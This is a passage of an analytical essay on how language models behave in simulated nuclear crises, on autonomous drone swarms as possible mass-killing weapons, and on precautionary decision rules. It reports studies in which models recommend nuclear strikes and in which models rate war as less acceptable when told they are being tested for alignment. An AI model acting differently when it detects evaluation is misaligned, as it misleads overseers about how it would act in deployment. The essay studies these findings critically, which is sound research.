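The study's widely quoted figure of 95 percent is easy to misread. Payne uses it both for the share of games in which each side made nuclear signals and for the share that saw "tactical nuclear use". Each share is 20 out of 21 games, and a game counts toward the second if just one side used tactical nuclear weapons once. The one game without such use must be the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear signal.

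The 95 percent figure covers every rung from the first tactical strike upwards. Two of these rungs, the threat to destroy cities and the final warning, do not involve firing a weapon, so a model may have fired one in fewer than 95 percent of games.

The number is an even worse measure of how large a share of the models' choices were nuclear. Out of about 650 choices in the tournament, Payne counts 28 at the tactical level or above that had another turn after them. This count leaves out choices made on the last turn of a game, but even if all of those had been nuclear, nuclear choices would make up only about 11 percent of the total.

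### Rules that reward escalation

Eight of the 30 rungs were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to unconditional withdrawal. No model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may leave models able to learn escalation but not surrender, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

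The rules of the game suggest a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. A side that conceded while its opponent attacked would have lost more territory than if it had done nothing. Ending the crisis peacefully earned no points. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models could not see these formulas, but they saw how the territory changed after every turn.

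The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down. In another, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate" while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of this second scenario, which was roughly what the briefing recommended. But Claude, playing the same scenario, noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and opened by sending its forces back to their starting positions.

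The three models behaved differently despite having the same briefings and scoring, so the rules of the game don't fully explain the escalation. But without human players in the same game, we can't tell how much of it was due to the models. A colonel who was told that hesitation meant annihilation, and who lost territory every time he held back, might also have chosen the nuclear options.

Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves. Because the scoring penalized backing down here as well, this may not be the failure of deterrence that Payne takes it to be.

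### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In the nine games with no deadline other than a general limit of 40 turns, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. The other twelve games ended at a fixed turn between the 12th and the 20th, and whoever held more territory at that point won. In these, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight games against other models. The median of its highest rung per game was 175, which stands for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, in the games without a deadline and 900 in the games with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000.

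Restraint makes sense while a player still has another turn to recover. On the last turn of a simulated contest for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind, reasoned that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons, and launched a tactical nuclear strike. Payne suspects that training to produce answers people approve of had given the model a high threshold for violence but no absolute prohibition. He concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

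The deadline may not fully explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one. The games with deadlines included one about a first strike and another in which defeat meant the end of the regime and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders, while the open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the threat to survival, to the deadline or to both. Payne mentions early rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 held back even when told that it had to strike first to survive. This supports the deadline as the explanation, although none of the nine open-ended games in the tournament used that scenario.

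Either explanation makes it harder to certify a model as safe for crisis work. A real nuclear warning brings both a deadline of minutes and a threat to national survival, and a model that seems patient in an unhurried test may behave differently when facing them.

### A benchmark of 380,000 answers

In August 2026, researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI published a very different test. Scale AI has an interest in the subject because, according to Rivera and colleagues, it is developing military decision systems based on language models for the US government.

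Jensen and colleagues had two international relations scholars write 151 short scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate, and a model picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The rest are about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by placing different real countries in the decision-maker's role and sometimes adding a sentence or two to raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options randomly reshuffled each time.

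The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their escalation answers. The lowest and highest rates came from two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM respectively. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose actual use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Jensen and colleagues consider the rarity of nuclear use consistent with the taboo that has held since 1945. They worry more about the threats, because staff who keep seeing them among a model's suggestions may come to see them as normal.

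A model's average behavior can hide the rare answers that matter most. Gemini recommended no escalation at all more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent. Whether it ranks first or last for restraint therefore depends on which rate is used.

The models' answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 percent of its prompts, and about four fifths of its nuclear answers came from those prompts. A staff officer who asked DeepSeek one of these questions only once would not know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent answers can still be bad advice. Gemini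 was by far the most consistent model in this part of the test.

The models' choices depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest rate. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser to Pakistan would know that. The ranking also does not carry over to foreign policy in general. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

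The added pressure had less effect than the choice of country. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

A multiple-choice test also limits what a model can recommend. GLM and Gemini rejected cooperation in about 70 percent of the arms control answers, but they could only choose between cooperating and refusing. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Models rejected the listed options less often in the escalation questions, in 12 of 64 answers.

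### Why the two studies disagree on nuclear use

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, and the benchmark's figure of under 2 percent is a share of answers. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one in a game = 1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent

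At 10 percent per choice, about the highest rate consistent with Payne's counts, the chance of at least one nuclear strike would be 96 percent. Choices in a real game are not independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely. Still, the calculation shows that a model can seem very restrained on each question and yet use nuclear weapons in about half of all long crises.

The rest of the gap comes from the situations. In Payne's games, an opponent was escalating at the same time, losses accumulated, and holding back had visible downsides. In the benchmark, no opponent responds to the model's move and nothing happens afterwards. A government that consults a model repeatedly during a crisis is closer to the situation in Payne's games, while one that asks once for an opinion on a prepared list of options is closer to the benchmark.

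GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and in a third, so the tests can be compared on the same model. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a rival with no nuclear weapons. The rival could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians and told the model that its country's leaders expected to win. In English, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every run, even when its side was already certain to win. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of benchmark answers and rarely crossed the tactical threshold in Payne's open-ended games.

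A claim about how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons therefore means little without a description of the task. Touchent's scenario is the least like a real crisis, because it removes retaliation and mass death, the two main reasons not to launch. Some models still showed restraint when their side was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs.

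### What a sentence or a language can change

Touchent was mainly interested in how language affected the decision to launch. Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the already-winning version fell from 40 percent to zero when the whole prompt was in Japanese. To find out why, he kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned victims and moral consequences, which the prompt had left out.

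Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, with its many words for the victims and remains of the bombings, steers the model towards human consequences. This is plausible but untested, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The effect appeared only in the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Switching to Japanese may also be an unreliable safeguard, because small changes to the prompt can have large effects. Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent when the prompt told it to do its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway.

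The newest models in these experiments change their answers just as easily. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a full-scale war. The prompts varied the likelihood of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of them began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

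That sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7, with drops of 5 to 27 points across all 20 models. Without it, the likelihood of success had the largest influence on the answers for 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest influence for 12. This change occurred mostly because success and public support mattered less. There was no clear general increase in the weight given to civilian deaths.

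Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and few evaluators would announce their purpose as bluntly as his sentence did. But a model may detect subtler signs that it is in a safety test, and the result could then overstate how restrained it would be at a military headquarters.

The wargames could exaggerate the danger while safety tests understate it, and no one yet knows by how much. Touchent presented his scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model that treats the task as a game may play to win, as people do when they conquer continents in a board game.

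### Attempts to reduce escalation

If wording has this much influence, users might be able to choose wording that restrains a model. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, tried this by rebuilding the wargame Rivera's team had used. They ran all eight nations on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and used only the neutral scenario. They chose Mistral because they expected it to be hard to restrain, since the version of GPT-4 without training on human preferences had escalated the most in the original study.

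The first remedy was to change the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. A lower temperature makes its output more predictable. The second was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The added text either summarised research on escalation, told the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others, or told it to think about ways to de-escalate. Elbaum and Panter ran each variant ten times and compared its average escalation score with the average for the unchanged game.

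| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 57% |

The lowest temperature setting and the de-escalation instruction each cut violent actions by more than 80 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They think the government will use the models whatever researchers advise, and would do better to learn some simple precautions. This is sound practical advice, since a planner who is already using a model loses nothing by asking it to consider how the other side might misread a move.

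The experiment is weaker as an argument against restrictions. It measured escalation but not whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Ten simulations of the unchanged game produced about six nuclear actions, and ten with the de-escalation instruction produced none. That is encouraging, but if the instruction still left a one in four chance of a nuclear action in each simulation, ten simulations would produce none about 6 percent of the time.

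Reflection may also not be enough under pressure. Payne required every model to assess its situation and rate the risk of miscalculation before it acted. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of further escalation, and threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn. Payne's prompts differed from Elbaum and Panter's and did not ask for ways to de-escalate, so his result does not directly refute theirs. But it is a reason to test their instruction in a game where one side is losing and time is running out, rather than in a world that starts at peace.

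A low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps if the problem is rare, extreme answers but not if the most likely answer is itself dangerous. Whoever writes the prompt can also push the model toward escalation. An official who wants a strike could tell the model that delay means defeat, perhaps without intending to influence it, because people talk that way in a crisis.

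### The missing human

These experiments all end with the model's answer. In a real headquarters, somebody would read that answer, and whether it made war more likely would depend on what that person did next. Rivera and colleagues feared that if people relied too heavily on the model's advice, it would in practice make the decisions. Advice can also influence people who reject it. A general who rejects a proposed nuclear strike may bomb an air base instead and consider that moderate.

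No published experiment appears to have tested people advised by language models in a military crisis. Jensen and colleagues list this as future work. The studies of automation bias in cadets and Israeli personnel dealt with identifying aircraft and approving strikes. People can check those decisions against a picture or an intelligence file, but they cannot check a prediction that a rival will back down if threatened in the same way.

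Research outside the military offers a possible design for testing how a model's advice affects decisions in a crisis. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants took advice from another person and others from a language model. The researchers called both "an advisor" so that participants would react to the advice and not to the idea of a machine. A similar experiment could give experienced officials the same crisis scenario with a model's advice, a colleague's advice or no advice, and record what they decide.

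The group without advice would matter most, because the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues left them out partly because experts disagree so much that a fair sample would have to be large. Without that comparison, it is uncertain whether a model's advice would make a crisis more or less dangerous. A model that recommends nuclear threats in a fifth of its answers would increase the danger if the officials it advised would otherwise hardly ever consider such threats, but it could reduce the danger if they would otherwise have made them more often than that.

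## Autonomous weapons as a means of mass killing

A handful of leaders can order a nuclear strike that destroys a city, but mass killing with simpler weapons has usually required many people. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that roughly 200,000 people took part.

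Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, fears that autonomous weapons could remove the need for many people to take part in mass killing. He makes this scalability argument in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. If weapons can find and attack people without supervision, their owner can simultaneously launch as many as he can buy, and the number of people he can kill no longer depends on how many others are willing to help. Russell expects the result to be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". They would be selective because their owner could program them to kill only the men of fighting age in a city, or only one ethnic group. The killing could grow from ten people to a hundred thousand without crossing a line as clear as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

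Autonomy would mainly reduce the number of people who have to take part knowingly in a mass killing. Suppose a pilot can fly ten attacks a day. An army that wants to make 100,000 attacks in one day needs 10,000 pilots. If the drones choose their own targets and one person can launch 500 of them, it needs 200 people. Others still have to build and transport the drones, but they may not know what the drones are for.

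The argument assumes that the weapons are cheap to make in huge numbers, that they work without pilots, that the victims can't stop them, and that somebody wants to use them for mass killing. In 2017, Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones massacre politicians and students. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, called it science fiction in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). In objections quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no defence against them, and that terrorists could get hold of them and launch large coordinated attacks. The war in Ukraine has since produced evidence on several of these points.

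### Two million drones a year

In 2023, Maas and colleagues judged that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, citing a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The forecast was presumably about larger aircraft, and many of Ukraine's drones carry only cameras, but production is still a much weaker barrier than it seemed.

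Few of those drones had any AI. In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of that year's output. According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range drones began using AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, so the share has probably grown a lot.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose estimate Maas and colleagues report, thought an autonomous drone could cost as little as 100 dollars. He assumed that half the attacks would fail and that delivery would double the price:

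100,000 casualties × $100 × 2 × 2 = $40 million

That is about the price of one North Korean nuclear warhead, which outside estimates put at 18 to 53 million dollars. Maas and colleagues judge that swarms would be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but might appeal to a state that cannot get fissile material or toxins.

Aguirre's assumption of two drones per casualty looks too low for a real war. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* reports a Ukrainian claim that drones kill or severely wound about 35,000 Russian troops a month, though nobody has independently checked this. Ukraine was building about 165,000 drones a month in 2024, or nearly five for each of those casualties, and it probably builds more now. The ratio would be different for unprotected civilians, because many of these drones are used only for surveillance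 or against vehicles, and soldiers take cover and shoot back.

If the Ukrainian claim is even roughly right, drones can cause enormous numbers of casualties without full autonomy, though doing so has taken years and a large force of pilots.

### Many drones or a swarm

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, uses "swarm" only for drones that communicate and adjust their behaviour to one another without human direction. He calls other large groups of drones, which people often also call swarms, "drones en masse". More than 3,000 drones can fly in formation at a corporate light show, but World Economic Forum (2022) describes these displays as centrally controlled, so they are not swarms by Kallenborn's definition.

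| | Who picks the targets | Do the drones coordinate? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many remotely piloted drones | Pilots | Only through their pilots | Everyday use in Ukraine |
| Many independent autonomous drones | Each drone | No | Reports from Ukraine in 2026 |
| Armed autonomous swarm | The drones together | Yes | Small experiments and disputed cases |

Russell's argument doesn't require drones to coordinate as a swarm. Ten thousand autonomous drones acting independently would waste many attacks on the same targets, but none would need a pilot. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Ukraine's drones mostly have remote pilots and do not cooperate, and that swarming will probably arrive over the next several decades. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could soon launch a perfectly coordinated attack, but it is a weaker objection to Russell's argument.

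It is harder to settle how autonomous individual drones have become. CSIS, relying mostly on evidence from 2024, found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., February 2026) still reported that humans kept control of lethal decisions and that small human-machine teams were more practical than swarms. Usually a person picks the target and software flies the drone over the last stretch. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer in Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides could already use more autonomy but seldom did, and that he expected this to change within 18 months.

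The reports from summer 2026 about Ukraine's Hornet and the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia suggest that he was right. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, also from 2026, says that full autonomy does not exist in Ukraine, but it relies on the older CSIS research, so it is not evidence against the newer reports. Its figure of more than 22,000 uncrewed missions in the first three months of the year includes machines that people steered.

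Earlier claims of autonomous attacks are also uncertain. Russell accepts a United Nations report that drones in Libya autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in 2020. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn says the incident is not a clear example of autonomous use. He is more confident about Israel. In *Swarming Drones*, he describes it as the first state to use a drone swarm in combat, in May 2021.

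Partial autonomy already reduces the number of skilled people an army needs. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent, and that soldiers can learn to use such drones in half an hour to a day. Russell worries that armies will no longer depend on human operators. That dependence weakens gradually, well before a machine chooses its own targets.

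Russell argues that unreliability will not protect people from autonomous weapons, because the owner of a weapon that works 80 percent of the time can send three. If their failures are independent, all three fail only 0.8 percent of the time. But copies of the same software can fail together, so a decoy that defeats one weapon may defeat all three.

How reliable the software has to be also depends on the aim. An army that wants to obey the law needs drones that can tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, and Kallenborn thought in 2020 that drones would not be able to do this in the near term. Someone who wants to kill everyone in a district does not need that ability. Killing only one ethnic group would require much better recognition, and mistakes might kill the attacker's own supporters.

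### Jamming and interception

Jamming was long the main defence against small drones, but Kostiuk and colleagues write that fibre-optic control cables and computer vision have made it much less effective. Ukraine has returned to physically stopping drones. Early in the war, it fired expensive missiles at cheap drones, which it could not afford to keep doing. It has since added mobile gun crews and low-cost interceptor drones, and brought the two sides' costs close to parity in areas far behind the front.

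AI has helped both attackers and defenders. According to The Strategist, it guides Ukraine's newer and faster interceptors and makes mid-range attack drones harder for Russia to stop. The drones in a true swarm would have to communicate with each other, so a defender could try to jam their links, a weakness that independent drones lack.

A city's success against ordinary nightly drone attacks becomes a worse guide to how it would fare as attacks get larger. Suppose a city has enough interceptors to shoot down 2,000 drones in a night and never misses. If the enemy sends 2,500 drones, 500 get through, but if it sends 10,000, 8,000 get through, so an attack four times as large does 16 times the damage. However, an attack of that size is much harder to prepare in secret.

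Scharre was right that defences exist. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 systems on the market for countering aerial drones, and far fewer options exist against a nuclear or chemical attack. But he also points out that civilians, who would be the ones killed in a massacre, have little or no such protection.

### Whether to call them weapons of mass destruction

Russell thinks it self-evident that a system that lets someone kill a million people by typing a command is a weapon of mass destruction. The label would have practical consequences. One treaty bans weapons of mass destruction from the seabed without defining them, so it might cover some undersea swarms. By contrast, Human Rights Watch (2026) complains that more than a decade of talks on a treaty specifically about autonomous weapons has not led to formal negotiations. Public opinion may also depend on the kind of weapon. Kallenborn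 cites a 2012 poll in which 17 percent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent supported it if Syria used chemical weapons against its people.

US government agencies have used at least 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction". Kallenborn sets these aside and identifies three properties that distinguish nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from others: they can do far more harm, they cannot spare civilians, and they kill by unusual means such as disease or radiation. In his view, armed and fully autonomous drone swarms share the first two properties but not the third, because they would carry ordinary weapons. He still thinks they qualify as weapons of mass destruction.

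| Weapon | Scale | Discrimination | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | One can kill hundreds of thousands, quickly and reliably | Very poor, because of the size of the blast and the fallout | Radiation can do harm for years |
| Chemical | About 90,000 deaths in the First World War | Poor, because wind can carry the agent | Days or weeks for some agents |
| Biological | Potentially enormous, but attacks rarely achieve it | Poor, and some diseases spread | As long as the disease spreads |
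| Armed autonomous swarm | Grows with the number of drones | Poor for now, but software could improve it | Depends on power supply and weather |

The table's row on drone swarms is the most speculative, since nobody has seen a large swarm in combat. Maas and colleagues quote Kallenborn's view that swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though not that of most modern nuclear weapons. He argues that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass harm because its owner can always add drones. Adding drones differs from adding rifles, which are not considered weapons of mass destruction, because each rifle needs someone to fire it. Kallenborn's argument therefore depends on Russell's point that autonomous weapons don't each need a human operator.

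Kallenborn counts swarms as weapons of mass destruction partly because they can't distinguish between people well enough, while Russell fears them partly because he thinks they will be able to. Better recognition software would weaken Kallenborn's argument, as he more or less concedes, but strengthen Russell's, because a government could use an accurate weapon to kill members of one group and spare their neighbours.

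Other critics object to the term "weapon of mass destruction" itself. An article in War on the Rocks cites the complaint that the term made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones before the 2003 invasion. On the other side, Weber (2023) argues in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* that armies and arms companies play down the danger by presenting autonomous weapons as precise and clean. In START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, Kallenborn himself likens swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons. That comparison is more useful than the label alone, which may lead people to imagine something much worse.

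### Why an army might not want one

Armies have several reasons not to build a swarm for killing civilians. Kallenborn expects it to be a poor deterrent, because an enemy could hope to shoot it down or disrupt its software but would have much less hope of stopping a nuclear attack. Commanders also worry about losing control. An error in the code could turn the swarm on their own troops, or send it into a neutral country and bring a new enemy into the war. Most of the states best able to build a huge swarm also have nuclear weapons already.

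These reasons are less persuasive when the drones already exist for another purpose. Russia and Ukraine are adding autonomy to their drones to fight each other. An army with a million autonomous drones for use against soldiers could later turn them on a city. It would not have to decide in advance to build a weapon for massacres, whereas Scharre assumes that it would.

Maas and colleagues accept that swarms could in principle inflict mass casualties on cities, but part of their reasoning for doubting a global catastrophe is out of date. At Aguirre's rate of two drones per victim, reaching their threshold of a million deaths would take two million drones, about as many as Ukraine built in 2024. Most of those drones, however, needed pilots and had short ranges. An attacker would have to get similar numbers of autonomous drones past defences in several regions of the world, and would need a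 reason to prefer them to missiles. The conclusion still seems right, although it now depends more on defences, delivery and motive than on manufacturing capacity.

They leave open whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe if they carried other weapons of mass destruction, or if a government used them for mass repression or genocide.

### A government against its own people

A government that attacks its own population avoids most of these obstacles. It controls the roads and airspace, and its victims live nearby and have no air defences. Kallenborn warns that the most brutal governments might be drawn to swarms as genocidal weapons, because software could look for visible ethnic traits.

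Such a government may lack people willing to shoot. In December 1989, Romania's army changed sides after days of violence against protesters, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A ruler with enough autonomous weapons might have survived a mutiny like these if a few hundred technicians had stayed loyal.

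Governments have killed millions of their own people without autonomous weapons. They have usually found enough killers by recruiting from a loyal group or punishing those who refused. Syria's government used chemical weapons against civilians and fought its own population for years, even though many soldiers deserted. A dictator who relied on autonomous weapons would also risk the few technicians who control them turning them against him.

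Autonomous weapons would therefore make the most difference to a ruler whose soldiers are about to abandon him. Such defections are rare, but they have brought down governments and saved many lives. The scalability argument is most convincing in these cases.

### Armed groups

The difficulty for armed groups is getting enough weapons. In 2020, Kallenborn knew of no group that had built a true swarm, but some had used many ordinary drones. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, attackers sent 13 improvised drones against two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it stopped all of them and that no one was injured. A rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive air-defence launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation.

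Scholars disagree about whether autonomy would help such groups more than the governments they fight. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* reports that Scharre and others expect it to favour weaker forces, which gain more from cheap weapons and may have fewer scruples about using them. It adds that wealthy governments reluctant to lose soldiers could also benefit.

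The software will probably spread more easily than the capacity to mass-produce drones. CSIS says that Ukrainian engineers build on freely available programs, although they encrypt the finished software to make it harder to copy. Maas and colleagues think an armed group would struggle to prepare a very large attack undetected, and that the attack would be unlikely to reach a global scale even if the group succeeded. The World Economic Forum article recommends that governments agree on measures to stop such groups from turning civilian production into very large numbers of weapons. This seems the right priority, because controls on mass production could still work after the software had spread.

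Terrorists can also kill many people without autonomous weapons. On September 11, 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, more than 150 for each attacker. A group with a few dozen autonomous drones could commit a terrible attack, but probably not a deadlier one. To kill on the scale Russell fears, it would need many thousands of drones, which it would most likely have to get from a state.

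## The precautionary argument and its objections

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a faulty warning is to start a nuclear war, or how likely autonomous drones are to carry out a massacre. Governments still have to decide whether to deploy AI in warning systems and drones, and supporters of restraint think governments may refuse without proof of the danger. These supporters often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify protective action before the harm is proven.

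The precautionary principle grew out of environmental and health policy, where regulators had often waited too long. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time scientists had established the link to lung disease. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further in the Wingspread statement of 1998, writing that people should take precautions in such cases and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

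### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, summarise them as a damage condition (the harm an activity might cause), a knowledge condition (how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the harm) and a remedy. Together they form the rule that if an activity might cause this damage, and we know this much about the link, we should apply this remedy.

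The precautionary argument can be tested on software that merges satellite and radar data and tells duty officers how likely it is that a nuclear attack has begun. The damage would be a mistaken launch. No AI system has ever caused one, but it is plausible that one could, because ordinary computers produced convincing false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and officers may trust a better system more.

Turner and Hartzell object that "precautionary measure" is too vague, since it can mean abstinence, prevention, mitigation or amelioration. Abstinence would keep the software out of warning centres. Prevention would make a mistaken launch less likely, for instance by showing officers each sensor's data separately. Keeping fewer missiles ready to fire at short notice would mitigate the harm. Amelioration means repairing the damage afterwards, which would be of little use after a nuclear war.

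The table shows three ways to fill in the parts.

| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Nuclear war | AI might conceivably contribute to one | No AI anywhere in NC3 |
| Middle | A mistaken launch | A plausible mechanism, supported by past false alarms | Officers see each sensor's data separately as well as the merged assessment |
| Narrow | A mistaken launch | Tests in which officers using the software accept more false alarms | Remove the software until it passes |

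A government could adopt any one of these versions and reject the others, so being for or against "the" precautionary principle means little. The narrow version is close to ordinary safety regulation. Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence a version requires, the less useful it is in the uncertain cases that people wanted the principle for.

### A bet with unknown odds

An economist would normally compare the options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In an illustrative case, deploying a system gains 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 1,000. If p is the probability that deployment causes the catastrophe, then

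expected value of deployment = 1 − 1,000 × p

This is zero when p is 0.1 percent, the break-even probability. Below that, deployment is worth the risk, and above it, it isn't.

Suppose that expert estimates of p range from 0.001 percent to 1 percent. Deployment has an expected gain of 0.99 units at the low end and an expected loss of 9 units at the high end. Because the break-even point lies within this range, an expected-value calculation doesn't settle whether to deploy.

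Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends largely on which kind of average is used. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 0.5 percent, at which deployment loses about 4 units. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for estimates that differ this much, is about 0.03 percent, at which deployment gains about 0.7 units.

Restraint also carries a risk. If a country has a 1 percent chance of losing a war because it lacks the system, and that defeat counts as −100 units, restraint has an expected value of −1. The two options are then equal when 1 − 1,000 × p = −1, which raises the break-even probability to 0.2 percent, still inside the range.

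The chance of losing the war would have to be much higher, above 9 percent, for deployment to come out ahead on every estimate. At 9 percent, the break-even probability reaches 1 percent, the top of the range. Supporters of restraint therefore have to show both that the catastrophe would be large and that restraint is unlikely to lead to defeat. Many people doubt the second claim because rivals may not hold back.

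### Choosing by the worst outcome

The maximin rule doesn't require probabilities, because it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, deployment could lose a net 999 units and restraint could lose 100, so maximin favours restraint whatever p is. A related rule, minimax regret, picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off a decision-maker is than if he had chosen the other option. It also favours restraint, because the maximum regret is 999 for deployment and 101 for restraint.

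Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 units or 6, depending on circumstances, with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is one unit better, even if the worse circumstances have only a 1 percent chance of occurring.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to certain cases. His "Rawlsian core precautionary principle", which takes its name from the political philosopher John Rawls, recommends maximin only if four conditions hold:

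- Decision-makers cannot know the probabilities, or have only extremely insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, which excludes threats that aren't credible.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The premium is a small, certain loss, while going without could mean ruin.

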